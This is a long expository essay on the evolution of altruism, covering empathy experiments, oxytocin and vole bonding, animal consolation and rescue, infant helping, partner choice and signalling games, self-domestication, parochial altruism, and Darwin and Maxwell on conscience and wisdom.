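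In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues asked 44 female students to watch another student, Elaine, perform a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students believed they were watching her on closed-circuit television, but she was an actress on a recording. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. A research assistant then suggested that the observer might be willing to take her place.

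The researchers told some of the women that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials. They told the others that they could go. To vary concern, they gave each woman a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very like her own or very different. People tend to feel more for those who resemble them. With 11 women in each condition, these proportions agreed to take the shocks:

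| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine dissimilar (low concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine similar (high concern) | 91% | 82% |

When they could leave, most women who felt little concern did, as we would expect if they wanted to end their own discomfort. Most of those who felt more concern stayed to help, although leaving would have spared them the sight of Elaine's pain. The groups were small, and the difference between 91% and 82% is one woman. But an egoist who claims the women helped only to relieve their own distress has to explain why ten of the eleven in the high-concern group volunteered for shocks when they could have walked out.

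Batson's team found the same pattern with other kinds of need and other ways of making escape easy. The pattern did not hold in one experiment, where the researchers said the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". People who felt concern for the victim then behaved like egoists and helped less when they could leave. This suggests that the concern these experiments produced was fairly weak. It does not refute Batson, since someone can want another person's good for its own sake and want to avoid severe pain even more.

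However, a woman who left the room might expect to keep thinking about Elaine and remain distressed. An egoist could then say that the women who felt concern helped because only helping would give them peace of mind. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to forget a victim. Those who felt concern still helped even when they expected to forget her easily.

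Fear of blame did not explain the results either. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend, and then had a chance to spend time with her. The experimenters told some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively. Half believed that nobody would know if they refused, because the notes and replies were in sealed envelopes and Janet would not hear that they had been given the chance. The students who imagined her feelings offered more time whether or not anyone would find out.

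The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people help because they feel a sense of oneness with the person in need, and so are partly helping themselves, rather than because they feel concern. They measured oneness by asking people to pick from pairs of overlapping circles and to say how readily they would use the word "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that neither answer shows that people confuse themselves with anybody else. A thirty-year-old who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the seventy-year-old who benefits, but someone who says "we" about a friend still knows that they are two people. Batson's team also repeated the work with what they considered better methods and found that concern did affect helping.

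Most of these experiments were small, but a preregistered online study of 680 people by William McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018 also found clear support for the link between concern and helping. The link alone doesn't establish why people helped. In a 2020 meta-analysis, McAuliffe and others found that instructions to imagine someone's feelings produced little more concern than no instructions at all, while instructions to stay objective reduced it. If so, some of the "high-concern" participants were responding as they would have without instructions.

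Some explanations other than altruism remain. Sealed envelopes cannot hide a decision from an all-knowing God, so believers may have helped because they feared divine punishment. People may also have an ultimate desire to follow their society's norms, or may help out of habit without pursuing any goal. The encyclopedia entry by Stich, Schulz and others that raises these objections concludes that Batson has made a strong case against several forms of egoism but has not proved that altruism exists. That conclusion about proof is fair, but a general norm of helping does not explain why the women helped Elaine when she seemed similar to them and abandoned her when she seemed dissimilar as easily as simple concern for her does.

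### From parental care to attachment

Most female rats that have never given birth avoid or even attack pups. In 1979, Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange injected the hormone oxytocin into the brains of such females, and many began to behave like mothers. Oxytocin also drives contractions in labour and releases milk, so it reaches high levels just when a mammal needs to start caring for her young. Many biologists suspect that the same system later evolved to attach adults to each other as well.

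The main evidence comes from voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and raise their young together, while the closely related montane and meadow voles mostly do not. To test for a bond, researchers tether a vole's partner at one end of an enclosure and a stranger at the other, then measure how long the vole huddles with each. In the 1990s, they found that oxytocin in the brain made female prairie voles prefer a partner even without mating, and that blocking oxytocin receptors with drugs prevented the preference from forming. Prairie voles also have more oxytocin receptors than montane voles in some reward-related brain areas.

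In 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and colleagues complicated this account when they used gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors and found that both males and females still preferred their partners. The females could also give birth and nurse, though less successfully than normal voles. Perhaps the earlier drugs also affected other receptors, or voles that lack the receptor from conception develop another way to bond. Annaliese Beery's group at Berkeley reported in 2025 that voles without the receptor took up to a week to form a preference for a same-sex companion, while normal voles needed about a day. Oxytocin therefore seems to make attachment faster and more selective, but it would be wrong to call it the chemical cause of love, because prairie voles can bond without its usual receptor.

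A vole that huddles with its partner is attached, but it may not care how its partner is doing. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy tried to explain how people became so interested in one another's minds. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), she observed that chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn, while human forager mothers often do. Efe babies in central Africa have an average of 14 caretakers in the first days of life. Human children also take much longer to become independent than young apes, yet forager mothers have babies closer together than chimpanzees do. Hrdy concluded that human mothers could not have managed this without help from fathers, grandmothers, older children and others.

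In her view, this changed which infants survived. A baby chimpanzee can count on its mother, but a human baby had to attract and keep the attention of several people. Babies who were better at reading faces and engaging adults got more care, so selection favoured an early interest in what others feel and intend. Adults who responded to other people's babies were usually helping relatives, which selection would favour under Hamilton's rule. Hrdy thinks this happened long before humans had large modern brains or language.

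Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested one consequence of the idea in 15 primate species, including humans. Each individual could pull food within reach of its group but got none itself. The more a species relied on care from individuals other than the mother, the more often its members provided food. Chimpanzees did much worse than species with shared care, including marmosets, which are far less clever. This supports a link between shared care and generosity, though a comparison of living species cannot establish what happened among human ancestors. Hrdy's argument about babies also explains their charm better than it explains compassion, because a baby can read adults well in order to be fed without caring about them. The adults' side of her account therefore has to explain most of the concern for others.

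### Consolation and rescue in other animals

After a fight between chimpanzees, a bystander sometimes approaches the loser and embraces or kisses it. Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen described this in 1979 and called it consolation. Orlaith Fraser and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced signs of stress in the loser, but an earlier study of another group found no such effect. A bystander might also approach to protect itself, since losers often attack others.

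Zanna Clay and de Waal found that young bonobos at a Congolese sanctuary were more likely to console others if they recovered quickly from their own upsets. If consolation were only a way to relieve the consoler's distress, we might expect the most easily upset animals to do it most. Bonobos raised by their mothers also consoled others more than orphans did. This fits the idea that concern for others develops out of maternal care, although orphans have suffered in other ways too.

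Rescues by apes are rare and hard to interpret. In 1996, a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago, and a female named Binti Jua picked him up and carried him to a door where staff could reach him. Keepers had raised her by hand and trained her to look after an infant, so she may have been doing what they taught her.

Experiments with rodents allow better control. James Burkett and colleagues (2016) separated pairs of prairie voles and gave one vole in each pair mild shocks. When the pair reunited, the unharmed vole groomed its partner more than usual, and its own stress hormones rose to match. It didn't do this for strangers, and meadow voles didn't do it at all. A drug that blocked oxytocin receptors in one part of the brain stopped the extra grooming.

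Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) shut a rat in a narrow tube with a door that only a rat outside could open. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 free rats learned to release a trapped cagemate, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions, such as an empty tube. When a second tube contained chocolate, the free rats usually opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat. Critics, including Alan Silberberg, argued that the free rat may simply want company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues later gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety, and the rats stopped freeing their companions but still opened the tube for chocolate. The trapped rat's plight therefore seems to matter to the free one. But we would expect the same result if the free rat only wanted to relieve its own distress, like the father who wants the crying to stop.

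In a 2025 study, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues placed mice with anaesthetised cagemates. The mice sniffed and groomed their unconscious companions, then bit at their mouths and pulled their tongues out, which opened the airway. When the researchers put a small object in an unconscious mouse's mouth, its companion removed it in about 80% of cases. Mice that received this attention recovered sooner. The mice did more for familiar companions than for strangers, and oxytocin-producing neurons were involved in the behaviour.

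An unconscious mouse does not squeal or struggle, so its companion is not just trying to stop an unpleasant noise. The behaviour is useful, and the mice had no chance to learn it from experience, but neither fact shows that they wanted their companions to recover. An inherited tendency to lick and pull at an unresponsive body could have the same effect, much as a bee can defend her relatives without wanting to. A better test of motive would offer the mouse an equally easy way to escape or to end its own arousal, as Batson did with people.

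### Infants and young children

Young children have had less time than adults to learn what others expect of them. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. The infants then chose between the two characters, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this to mean that humans are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

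Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, so a large collaboration called ManyBabies ran a bigger test, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in 2024. Researchers in 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Only 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. The study used videos instead of live puppets, which may have made the scene harder to follow. Even so, infants' preference for helpers is probably much weaker than the first study suggested, if it exists at all at that age. A strong preference would not have shown much about motive anyway, since a baby might reach for a helper because helpers are useful.

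In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult. He would drop a clothes peg and fail to reach it, or try to put magazines into a cupboard with closed doors. In control trials he threw the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had looked at them or asked. They helped much less when he did not seem to need it, so they were not just tidying up. Three chimpanzees raised by humans also handed over objects that an adult was reaching for, but did not help with more complicated problems.

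In later experiments, toddlers would leave a new toy or climb over obstacles to help, even when their parents were out of the room. Twenty-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing, which suggests that they had not been helping for rewards.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these studies do much less than Batson's to exclude selfish motives. Adults may have praised the children for helping at home, and a child may help because he wants approval. Piccinini and Schulz would count even an ultimate desire to help as "non-classical" altruism if the child acquired it through rewards, since he would have it only because he had benefited from it. This seems to be a point about where the desire came from. However the child acquired it, he now wants the adult to get his peg back. Young children are also poor at managing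 their reputations, which makes approval a less likely motive. Batson (2009) thought that much helping by children and other primates probably does not come from empathic concern. He left open whether it comes from some other altruistic motive.

In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tested whether two-year-olds want to help someone themselves or want that person to be helped. They measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal, as the children watched an adult who needed something out of reach. The children's pupils shrank about as much when another person helped as when they helped themselves, and stayed wider when nobody did. A child who wanted credit should have been bothered when someone else helped instead. But the children had no easy way to stop watching, so they may have wanted the adult to be helped partly to end their own discomfort.

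## Kindness to non-relatives and its limits

Parental love and shared childcare mostly benefit relatives, but people also nurse sick friends and pull strangers out of rivers. Reciprocity and reputation can make such help benefit the helper, but they reward both people who carefully track favors and people who help out of fondness. Those who help out of fondness may do better if others can tell the two apart and choose whom to deal with.

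### Partner choice and true friends

A tit-for-tat player responds to a bad partner by refusing to help him, while a player who can choose partners leaves him for someone better. Partner choice raises the standard of behavior because people must be more attractive than the other available partners, as well as good enough to avoid retaliation. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (2022) reports that people in laboratory games strongly prefer partners who have cooperated before. They also choose charity donors more often than non-donors, and in many cases donors are more cooperative.

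In 1996 Tooby and Cosmides described what they called the banker's paradox. Banks prefer to lend to people who can repay, so those who most need a loan are the least likely to get one. A forager with a broken leg is in the same position, since he needs weeks of food just when he has nothing to offer. A fair-weather friend, who helps only while she expects a return, will drop him, but a true friend will stay because she values him in particular. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that selection favoured people who looked for true friends and made themselves hard to replace.

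Both kinds of friend behave well in good times, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Cooperating to show that you care* (2021) models one way to distinguish them. One person can give something up to help another, who then decides whether to trust the helper with something she could steal. If only people with a stake in the other's welfare find this sacrifice worthwhile, then those who help will also repay trust.

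### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as love and guilt evolved partly because they help people make credible promises. Suppose two people want to open a shop together, and either could take money from the till without the other finding out. Both would gain from an honest partnership, but a purely self-interested person cannot credibly promise honesty, because both know she would profit by breaking her word. Someone who would feel wretched about robbing a friend can make that promise. She gives up the money she could have stolen, but gains partnerships that a purely self-interested person cannot get.

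This works only if other people can recognise the emotion and cheats cannot easily fake it. Frank pointed to blushing and to facial expressions that few people can produce at will. In 1993 he, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let small groups of students talk for half an hour before each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the others. About a quarter of all players defected, but among those whose partners expected them to defect, more than half did. However, *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (2013) found that students who had talked in threes, without knowing that a game would follow, predicted one another's choices no better than chance. Perhaps people can read intentions better when the conversation is about the game.

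Critics also objected that a sincere emotion need not last. People could evolve to love a partner until someone better comes along, and then leave.

### The envelope game

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, avoid this objection by changing what the partner observes. In each round of their game, a helper receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by defecting. She may look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. Her partner sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then ends or continues the relationship.

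Suppose that cooperation pays each of them 1 per round and that the chance of another round is 0.8, so an unbroken relationship lasts five rounds on average and pays each of them 5. In nine rounds out of ten, defecting would pay the helper 2. In the tenth, it would pay her 20. Every defection costs her partner 12. The expected payoffs, with the helper's first, are:

| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she defects |
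|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always cooperates | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Looks, always cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Looks, cooperates only when the temptation is small | 2.9, −0.3 | 10.4, −1.1 |
| Always defects | 3.8, −12 | 3.8, −12 |

If her partner tolerates looking, the helper's best plan is to look every time and defect when the 20 appears. This earns her 10.4 on average and leaves him worse off than if they had never met. If he leaves as soon as she looks, she can do no better than the 5 she gets by never looking.

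In general, let *a* be the helper's payoff from cooperating, *w* the chance of another round, *L* and *H* the small and large temptations, and *p* the chance that the temptation is small. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

The left side is the value of the whole relationship and the right side is the average temptation. Since 5 exceeds 3.8, the condition holds. A helper who looks knows what she is giving up, so others can rely on her only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the largest temptation: *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*. Since 5 is less than 20, others cannot rely on her. A helper who does not look will miss out on a temptation of 20, which with these numbers comes up in more than a third of relationships.

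Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by selection or imitation, using 10,000 random starting mixtures for each of 50 values of *a*. Cooperation without looking often took over, but some populations ended up with helpers who always defected and partners who always left, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. Cooperation without looking also needs enough partners who object to looking. In the numerical case, if fewer than about 72% of partners object, helpers who look and cooperate only when it benefits them will do better.

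This account requires only that people cannot check what cooperating would involve without others noticing, which is easier to believe than that love can never end. For example, someone who asks how long a favour will take shows that she is weighing whether to do it. The account also helps explain why friends don't keep track of favours. In one experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite, people became more cooperative towards a stranger who had just given them a gift, but not towards a friend who had done the same. Hoffman and colleagues predict that love will survive a single temptation but may fade after a permanent change, such as one partner's unexpected success.

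They conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who focus entirely on the benefits to others win more trust. That seems right, but the game rewards anyone who ignores what she would lose by helping, and a strict sense of duty or a fixed habit could also lead her to do that. Concern for a friend may still have an advantage over habit, since someone who cares will also try to find out what the friend needs.

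### Whether people trust uncalculated help

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two economic games. People who cooperated without weighing the cost were more trustworthy than those who weighed it, and others trusted them more. People were also more likely to cooperate in this way when others could see how they decided.

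Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated one of these experiments with 1,306 pairs of people. The first player had 10 pence and could pay to give 15 pence to someone whom another player had cheated. She knew that helping would cost her between 0 and 10 pence, and she could check the exact amount before deciding. The second player then chose how much of his money to send her. The experimenters tripled what he sent, and she decided how much to return.

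Among first players, 69% checked when the second player could see whether they had, compared with 78% when the second player could not. Helpers who hadn't checked returned 48.7% of the money, and those who had checked returned 43.5%. There was weaker evidence that second players anticipated this difference. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had. This gap was not statistically significant in the standard test, although a Bayesian analysis favoured a real effect. Among players who understood the instructions well, the figures were 68.3% and 62.7%. Second players responded far more to whether someone had helped at all, sending only about 29% to people who refused.

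Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one result from each of 26 papers, including the one by Jordan and colleagues. Their retest of the Jordan result had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as a failure in its entry for the paper, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Other results from the paper may still hold, and Engeler and Raihani's larger experiment supports some of them.

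Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had people divide some money and varied whether they knew beforehand that their choice might affect a later game of trust. Generosity won more trust when the giver had not known this and when observers could be sure that the generosity was real. Stingy players lied about their choice when they could, then betrayed those who trusted them. People do seem to care why others help, but uncalculated help had only a modest advantage in these experiments. The stakes were also only a few pence, far below the temptations that the envelope game is meant to explain.

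### How humans became gentler within groups

Partner choice does little good if a stronger individual can take what he wants. A dominant male chimpanzee can displace others from food and mates, and subordinates have few alternatives. Human ancestors must have found a way to restrain such individuals.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that they did so by joining forces against bullies. He had earlier surveyed reports on 48 small-scale societies and found that people controlled would-be leaders with criticism, ridicule, disobedience and desertion, and sometimes killed them. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, whom Richard Lee studied, belittle a successful hunter's kill to keep him from becoming arrogant. Lee also recorded how a community joined in killing a man who had murdered several people. Weapons would have made such coalitions safer, since a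 weak man with a spear can kill a strong man who is asleep. If bullies were killed or lost their mates often enough, selection would have favoured self-control.

The main objection is that recent foragers may be poor models for ancient ones. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that Pleistocene societies were probably diverse, and that some may have been large, settled and unequal. Boehm's evidence shows that people without a state can restrain bullies, but it doesn't show how consistently ancient people did so over hundreds of thousands of years, or how many fewer children bullies had as a result.

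The primatologist Richard Wrangham built on Boehm's idea in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He distinguishes reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or frustration, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Humans show unusually little reactive aggression. Wrangham and two colleagues estimated in 2006 that chimpanzees attack members of their own communities at least a hundred times as often as people in small-scale societies do, although the two species have similar death rates from violence between groups. Wrangham proposes that men used language to plan the execution of violent individuals, and that this domesticated humans over at least 300,000 years.

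His evidence comes partly from comparison with domestic animals. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began a Soviet experiment that bred foxes only for tameness. Some of their descendants had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, which suggested that these traits are by-products of selection against aggression. Modern people have smaller faces and teeth than earlier humans, and the sexes differ less. Many domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in the same ways.

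But Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had already bred for decades, and that some of the supposed by-products existed before his experiment. They also questioned whether domestic species share a set of traits. Cooking and softer food could explain some of the changes in human faces. The behavioural contrast with chimpanzees is well supported, but the bones don't establish its cause.

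Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed a different explanation, cultural group selection, in which groups competed through their customs. People copy those around them and punish those who deviate, so neighbouring groups can keep different norms even when individuals move between them. Groups whose norms support cooperation may then win more wars, attract more migrants or be imitated more often. Once such norms are in place, selection on genes may also favour people who find them easy to follow.

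Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries and found that about 8% of the variation in answers to a values survey was between countries, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. Competition between groups therefore has much more cultural than genetic variation to act on. The process can be slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of group extinction in New Guinea to estimate that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through competition between groups.

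Critics reply that cultural differences between groups don't show that competition between groups made people cooperative. Individuals may adopt a norm because they expect to benefit from it, or because a powerful minority imposes it. Norms also explain people's behaviour better than they explain their motives, since a man who shares his meat only because his neighbours would punish him isn't kind. The three accounts are compatible, and Boehm's coalitions could have enforced norms as well as removed bullies. Wrangham's account bears most directly on temperament, but it explains only why people became less violent to those around them, and not why they began to care about them.

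### War and parochial altruism

The men who plan a tyrant's execution could use the same skills to plan a raid on their neighbours. Chimpanzees also raid their neighbours, with much less planning. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees. They found that most victims belonged to other communities and that attackers typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one. At Ngogo in Uganda, one community killed many of its neighbours and took over their land. Its females then had more babies, and more of the babies survived. Selection can therefore favour cruelty to outsiders in animals that also console one another after a fight.

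Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) asked whether generosity and hostility might have evolved together. They simulated a population of small groups in which each individual inherited two traits. Altruists helped their group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant individuals gained from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial individuals were hostile and missed those gains. Only individuals who were both altruistic and parochial fought, because fighting endangered the fighter but benefited the whole group. Groups with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' descendants replaced the losers' dead.

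Neither altruism nor parochialism did well alone. Tolerant altruists lost out to selfish members of their own groups, and parochial individuals who would not fight gave up the benefits of trade without gaining anything in return. Together, the two traits, a combination Choi and Bowles called parochial altruism, could spread because parochial individuals provoked wars and groups with many altruists won them. The simulated populations were usually either selfish, tolerant and mostly peaceful, or generous, hostile and often at war.

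The simulation shows that war could have favoured generosity, but the result depends on how often groups fought and how many people died. Bowles (2009) tried to estimate war deaths from archaeological sites and reports on recent hunter-gatherers. In both, war accounted for an average of about 14% of deaths. He combined this with estimates of how much groups differed genetically, and concluded that selection could have supported help that lowered the altruist's fitness by a few per cent. That is a large reduction, because without a compensating advantage, a trait that lowers fitness by 3% would fall from 90% of a population to 10% in about 150 generations.

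Other researchers dispute the 14%. Brian Ferguson argued that the archaeological sites were unusually violent and that many ancient cemeteries show little or no sign of war. Critics also noted that settlers, not rival foragers, had killed many of the Ache of Paraguay whom Bowles counted. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 lethal attacks in 21 mobile forager societies and found that the killer acted alone in more than half of them. Most of the attacks arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or executions within the group. Nearly half of the 148 came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

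Some prehistoric foragers certainly fought. A 2021 re-examination of 61 skeletons from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan more than 13,000 years old, found injuries on about two-thirds of them. Some of the injuries had healed and others had not, which suggests repeated raids. But a few violent sites don't show how violent the whole Pleistocene was on average. Bowles's estimate is probably too high for many times and places, and his conclusion depends on war having been common over a long period.

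Present-day behaviour fits a milder version of the theory. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) combined more than 200 comparisons and found that people cooperate somewhat more with members of their own group. The difference came mainly from extra generosity to insiders rather than a wish to harm outsiders. Hostility seems to need more provocation, such as competition or fear. Compassion can also weaken within a group. Tania Singer and colleagues (2006) scanned people's brains as they watched others receive painful shocks. Men showed much less empathic response to someone who had cheated them in a game than to someone who had played fairly, and more activity in areas associated with reward.

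### Cheats and psychopathy

Robert Trivers expected selection to produce subtle cheats as well as reciprocators. A subtle cheat returns favours, but gives a little less than he gets or waits for a safe moment to stop. Trivers thought anger at unfairness evolved as a defence against cheating, and that cheats then evolved to imitate guilt and sympathy.

Frank used a simple model to show why honest people don't drive cheats out. Two cooperators earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator nothing. A cooperator can give up 1 to inspect potential partners and be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she picks a partner at random, she expects 4 times the share of cooperators in the population, so inspecting is worthwhile only when that share is below 75%. Above that level, cooperators stop inspecting and defectors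 do better. Below it, cooperators inspect and defectors have to deal with one another, so the population settles at about 75% cooperators.

Most people cheat a little, so they don't divide neatly into two types. In a 1997 experiment, Batson and colleagues asked students to assign a pleasant task and a dull one to themselves and another person, and gave them a coin to toss if they wished. About nine in ten of those who tossed it still got the pleasant task. They wanted to appear fair, perhaps even to themselves, without giving up the pleasant task.

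Psychopathy may be a more extreme case. Psychopaths feel little guilt or concern for others, and some are charming enough to exploit people repeatedly. By strict clinical criteria, they make up roughly 1% of adults. Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that psychopathy succeeds as a strategy only while it is rare, because most people are trusting until psychopaths become common enough to put them on guard. If so, psychopaths should still tend to spare their relatives. Daniel Krupp and colleagues (2012) found that, as this predicts, the more psychopathic of 289 violent offenders were less likely to have harmed relatives.

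However, psychopathic traits vary by degrees across the whole population, which fits poorly with the idea that psychopathy is a separate evolved strategy. A steady supply of harmful mutations could also explain why the traits persist at low levels. Nobody has shown that psychopaths in ancestral societies had as many surviving children as other people, so the hypothesis remains open.

### Whom evolved kindness reaches

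Evolved kindness extends to people who can't repay it. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held about $13. They were more honest when they had more to gain by keeping the wallet, even though they would probably never meet the owner. We would expect this from people who evolved to help without calculating what they will gain, when the owner's loss is obvious and returning the wallet takes only an email.

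Kindness is less dependable when it requires a large sacrifice or the recipient is an outsider, and least dependable when the giver's and recipient's groups are in conflict. Partner choice, in which people seek out good partners, leaves out anyone whom nobody wants as a friend, whether because of illness, poverty or a bad reputation.

Animals and people not yet born cannot choose partners or spread reputations. But concern responds to cues rather than to expected repayment, so a whimpering dog can still arouse it. A hen in a closed shed gives no such cue to the person who buys her eggs, and people who will live three centuries from now give none to anyone alive today.

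## Wisdom and moral reasoning

Wisdom, the capacity to judge well what matters and to act on it, is harder to explain in evolutionary terms than love, because a wise person may decide that something matters more than anything that helped her ancestors reproduce. Someone who comforts a whimpering dog is responding to a cue, but someone who stops buying eggs out of concern for hens she has never seen reached that decision partly by thinking. People can also ask whether their feelings are leading them well, and some do this better than others.

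### What a brilliant strategist can lack

Imagine a general who has never lost a campaign. He works out what the enemy commander believes, distrusts his own spies and prepares for several outcomes. In his last war, 40,000 people die so that he can conquer a province his country does not need. He wants it because a rival once failed to take it. Few people would call him wise, but explaining what he lacks takes some care.

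*Darwinian Theory Reinterpreted* (Maxwell, 2010) defines wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value, which involves both discovering it and bringing it about. By this definition, a general who expertly conquers a province without asking whether it was worth having lacks wisdom. This seems right, but the definition does not tell us what is of value. Someone who thought the conquest glorious could use the same definition to call the general wise.

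Psychologists need a definition of wisdom that they can measure. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, describe wise reasoning as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, expecting circumstances to change and looking for compromise. The general does most of this skilfully, and he would also compromise if a truce gave him time to bring up his guns. These habits help people judge well, but they can also serve a foolish aim.

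Aristotle dealt with this problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics* by separating practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen. Practical wisdom also requires good character, because character affects which goals seem worth pursuing. It requires experience too, which is why Aristotle thought a young person could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom. His account fits the general best, since the general is clever but chooses his wars out of vanity. It is also the hardest of these accounts to test, and it gives an evolutionary theory the most to explain, because foresight and good character may have different origins.

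### How selection without foresight produced foresight

Natural selection can favour animals that prepare for a drought before it happens, even though selection itself has no foresight. Suppose some foragers can picture the dry season and store food for it. When the rains return, more of their children have survived than their neighbours' children, so whatever inherited differences helped them plan become more common. This process produces brains that predict well as long as the future resembles the past in the ways that matter.

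Maxwell tries to break this development into small steps, none of which assumes the ability it is meant to explain. Maxwell (2001), *Evolution of Sentience, Consciousness and Language*, starts with feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, so it pursues a goal in a very minimal sense, without any thought. Random variation and selection could produce living things with much more elaborate controls of this kind.

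A creature can pursue a goal without representing it. Maxwell describes a wasp that puts her egg down near a hole, goes in to inspect the hole, then comes out to fetch the egg. If someone moves the egg slightly while she is inside, she puts it back and inspects the hole again, and she may repeat this many times. Each action triggers the next, and her brain doesn't represent the goal of burying the egg. A hunting tiger's brain does represent the goal of eating, and the tiger can reach that goal by different routes on different days. This contrast is probably too neat, because some wasps do stop repeating themselves. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who made such experiments famous, moved crickets that wasps had caught and found that wasps from one colony gave up the repeated inspections after two or three trials.

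Maxwell suggests that imagination grew out of this kind of control. An animal that represents food it does not yet have is close to imagining that it is eating. If it can also imagine crossing a river and drowning, it can learn from the mistake without dying. Once people could imagine being somewhere else, they could imagine being somebody else, and language let them compare what they imagined. They could then make long-term plans and discover that everyone dies. Nobody can check this sequence against fossils, but each step gives an advantage to the animal that takes it, so natural selection could have favored each one.

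In Maxwell's view, this history has left us badly prepared for wisdom. Evolution produced countless means to one fixed aim, survival and reproduction, but never equipped any species to change its basic aims. He thinks the trouble became serious with farming, when people had to plan months ahead despite desires suited to living day to day. His modern example is global warming, where governments took decades to begin responding to a danger scientists had already described.

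He seems right that people deal poorly with slow, distant dangers. But if Tooby and Cosmides are right that organisms carry out evolved adaptations instead of pursuing fitness, humans never had a single basic aim to change. They have many aims, including their children's welfare, their friends' respect and good food, and these conflict every day. A father who turns down a promotion to spend more time with his daughter is weighing one aim against another. Wisdom may have begun as an extension of this weighing, which people had to do anyway.

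### Darwin on conscience

Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as a human's. His explanation depends on some desires lasting longer than others. Suppose a man steals a neighbour's loaf because his hunger is stronger than his sympathy for the neighbour. An hour later the hunger has gone and he can hardly recall how it felt, but he still has his sympathy and his wish for other people's good opinion. Because he cannot help remembering the theft, he compares the faded desire with the feelings he still has, regrets what he did and resolves to act differently. Darwin used the word "conscience" for this looking back on past conduct as a guide to later conduct.

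Darwin illustrated the point with swallows, which sometimes migrate in late autumn and leave their last chicks to die. He imagined how a mother would suffer after migrating if she could not stop picturing her chicks in the cold. Real swallows have the maternal instinct and the urge to migrate, but apparently not the kind of memory that would make them compare the two.

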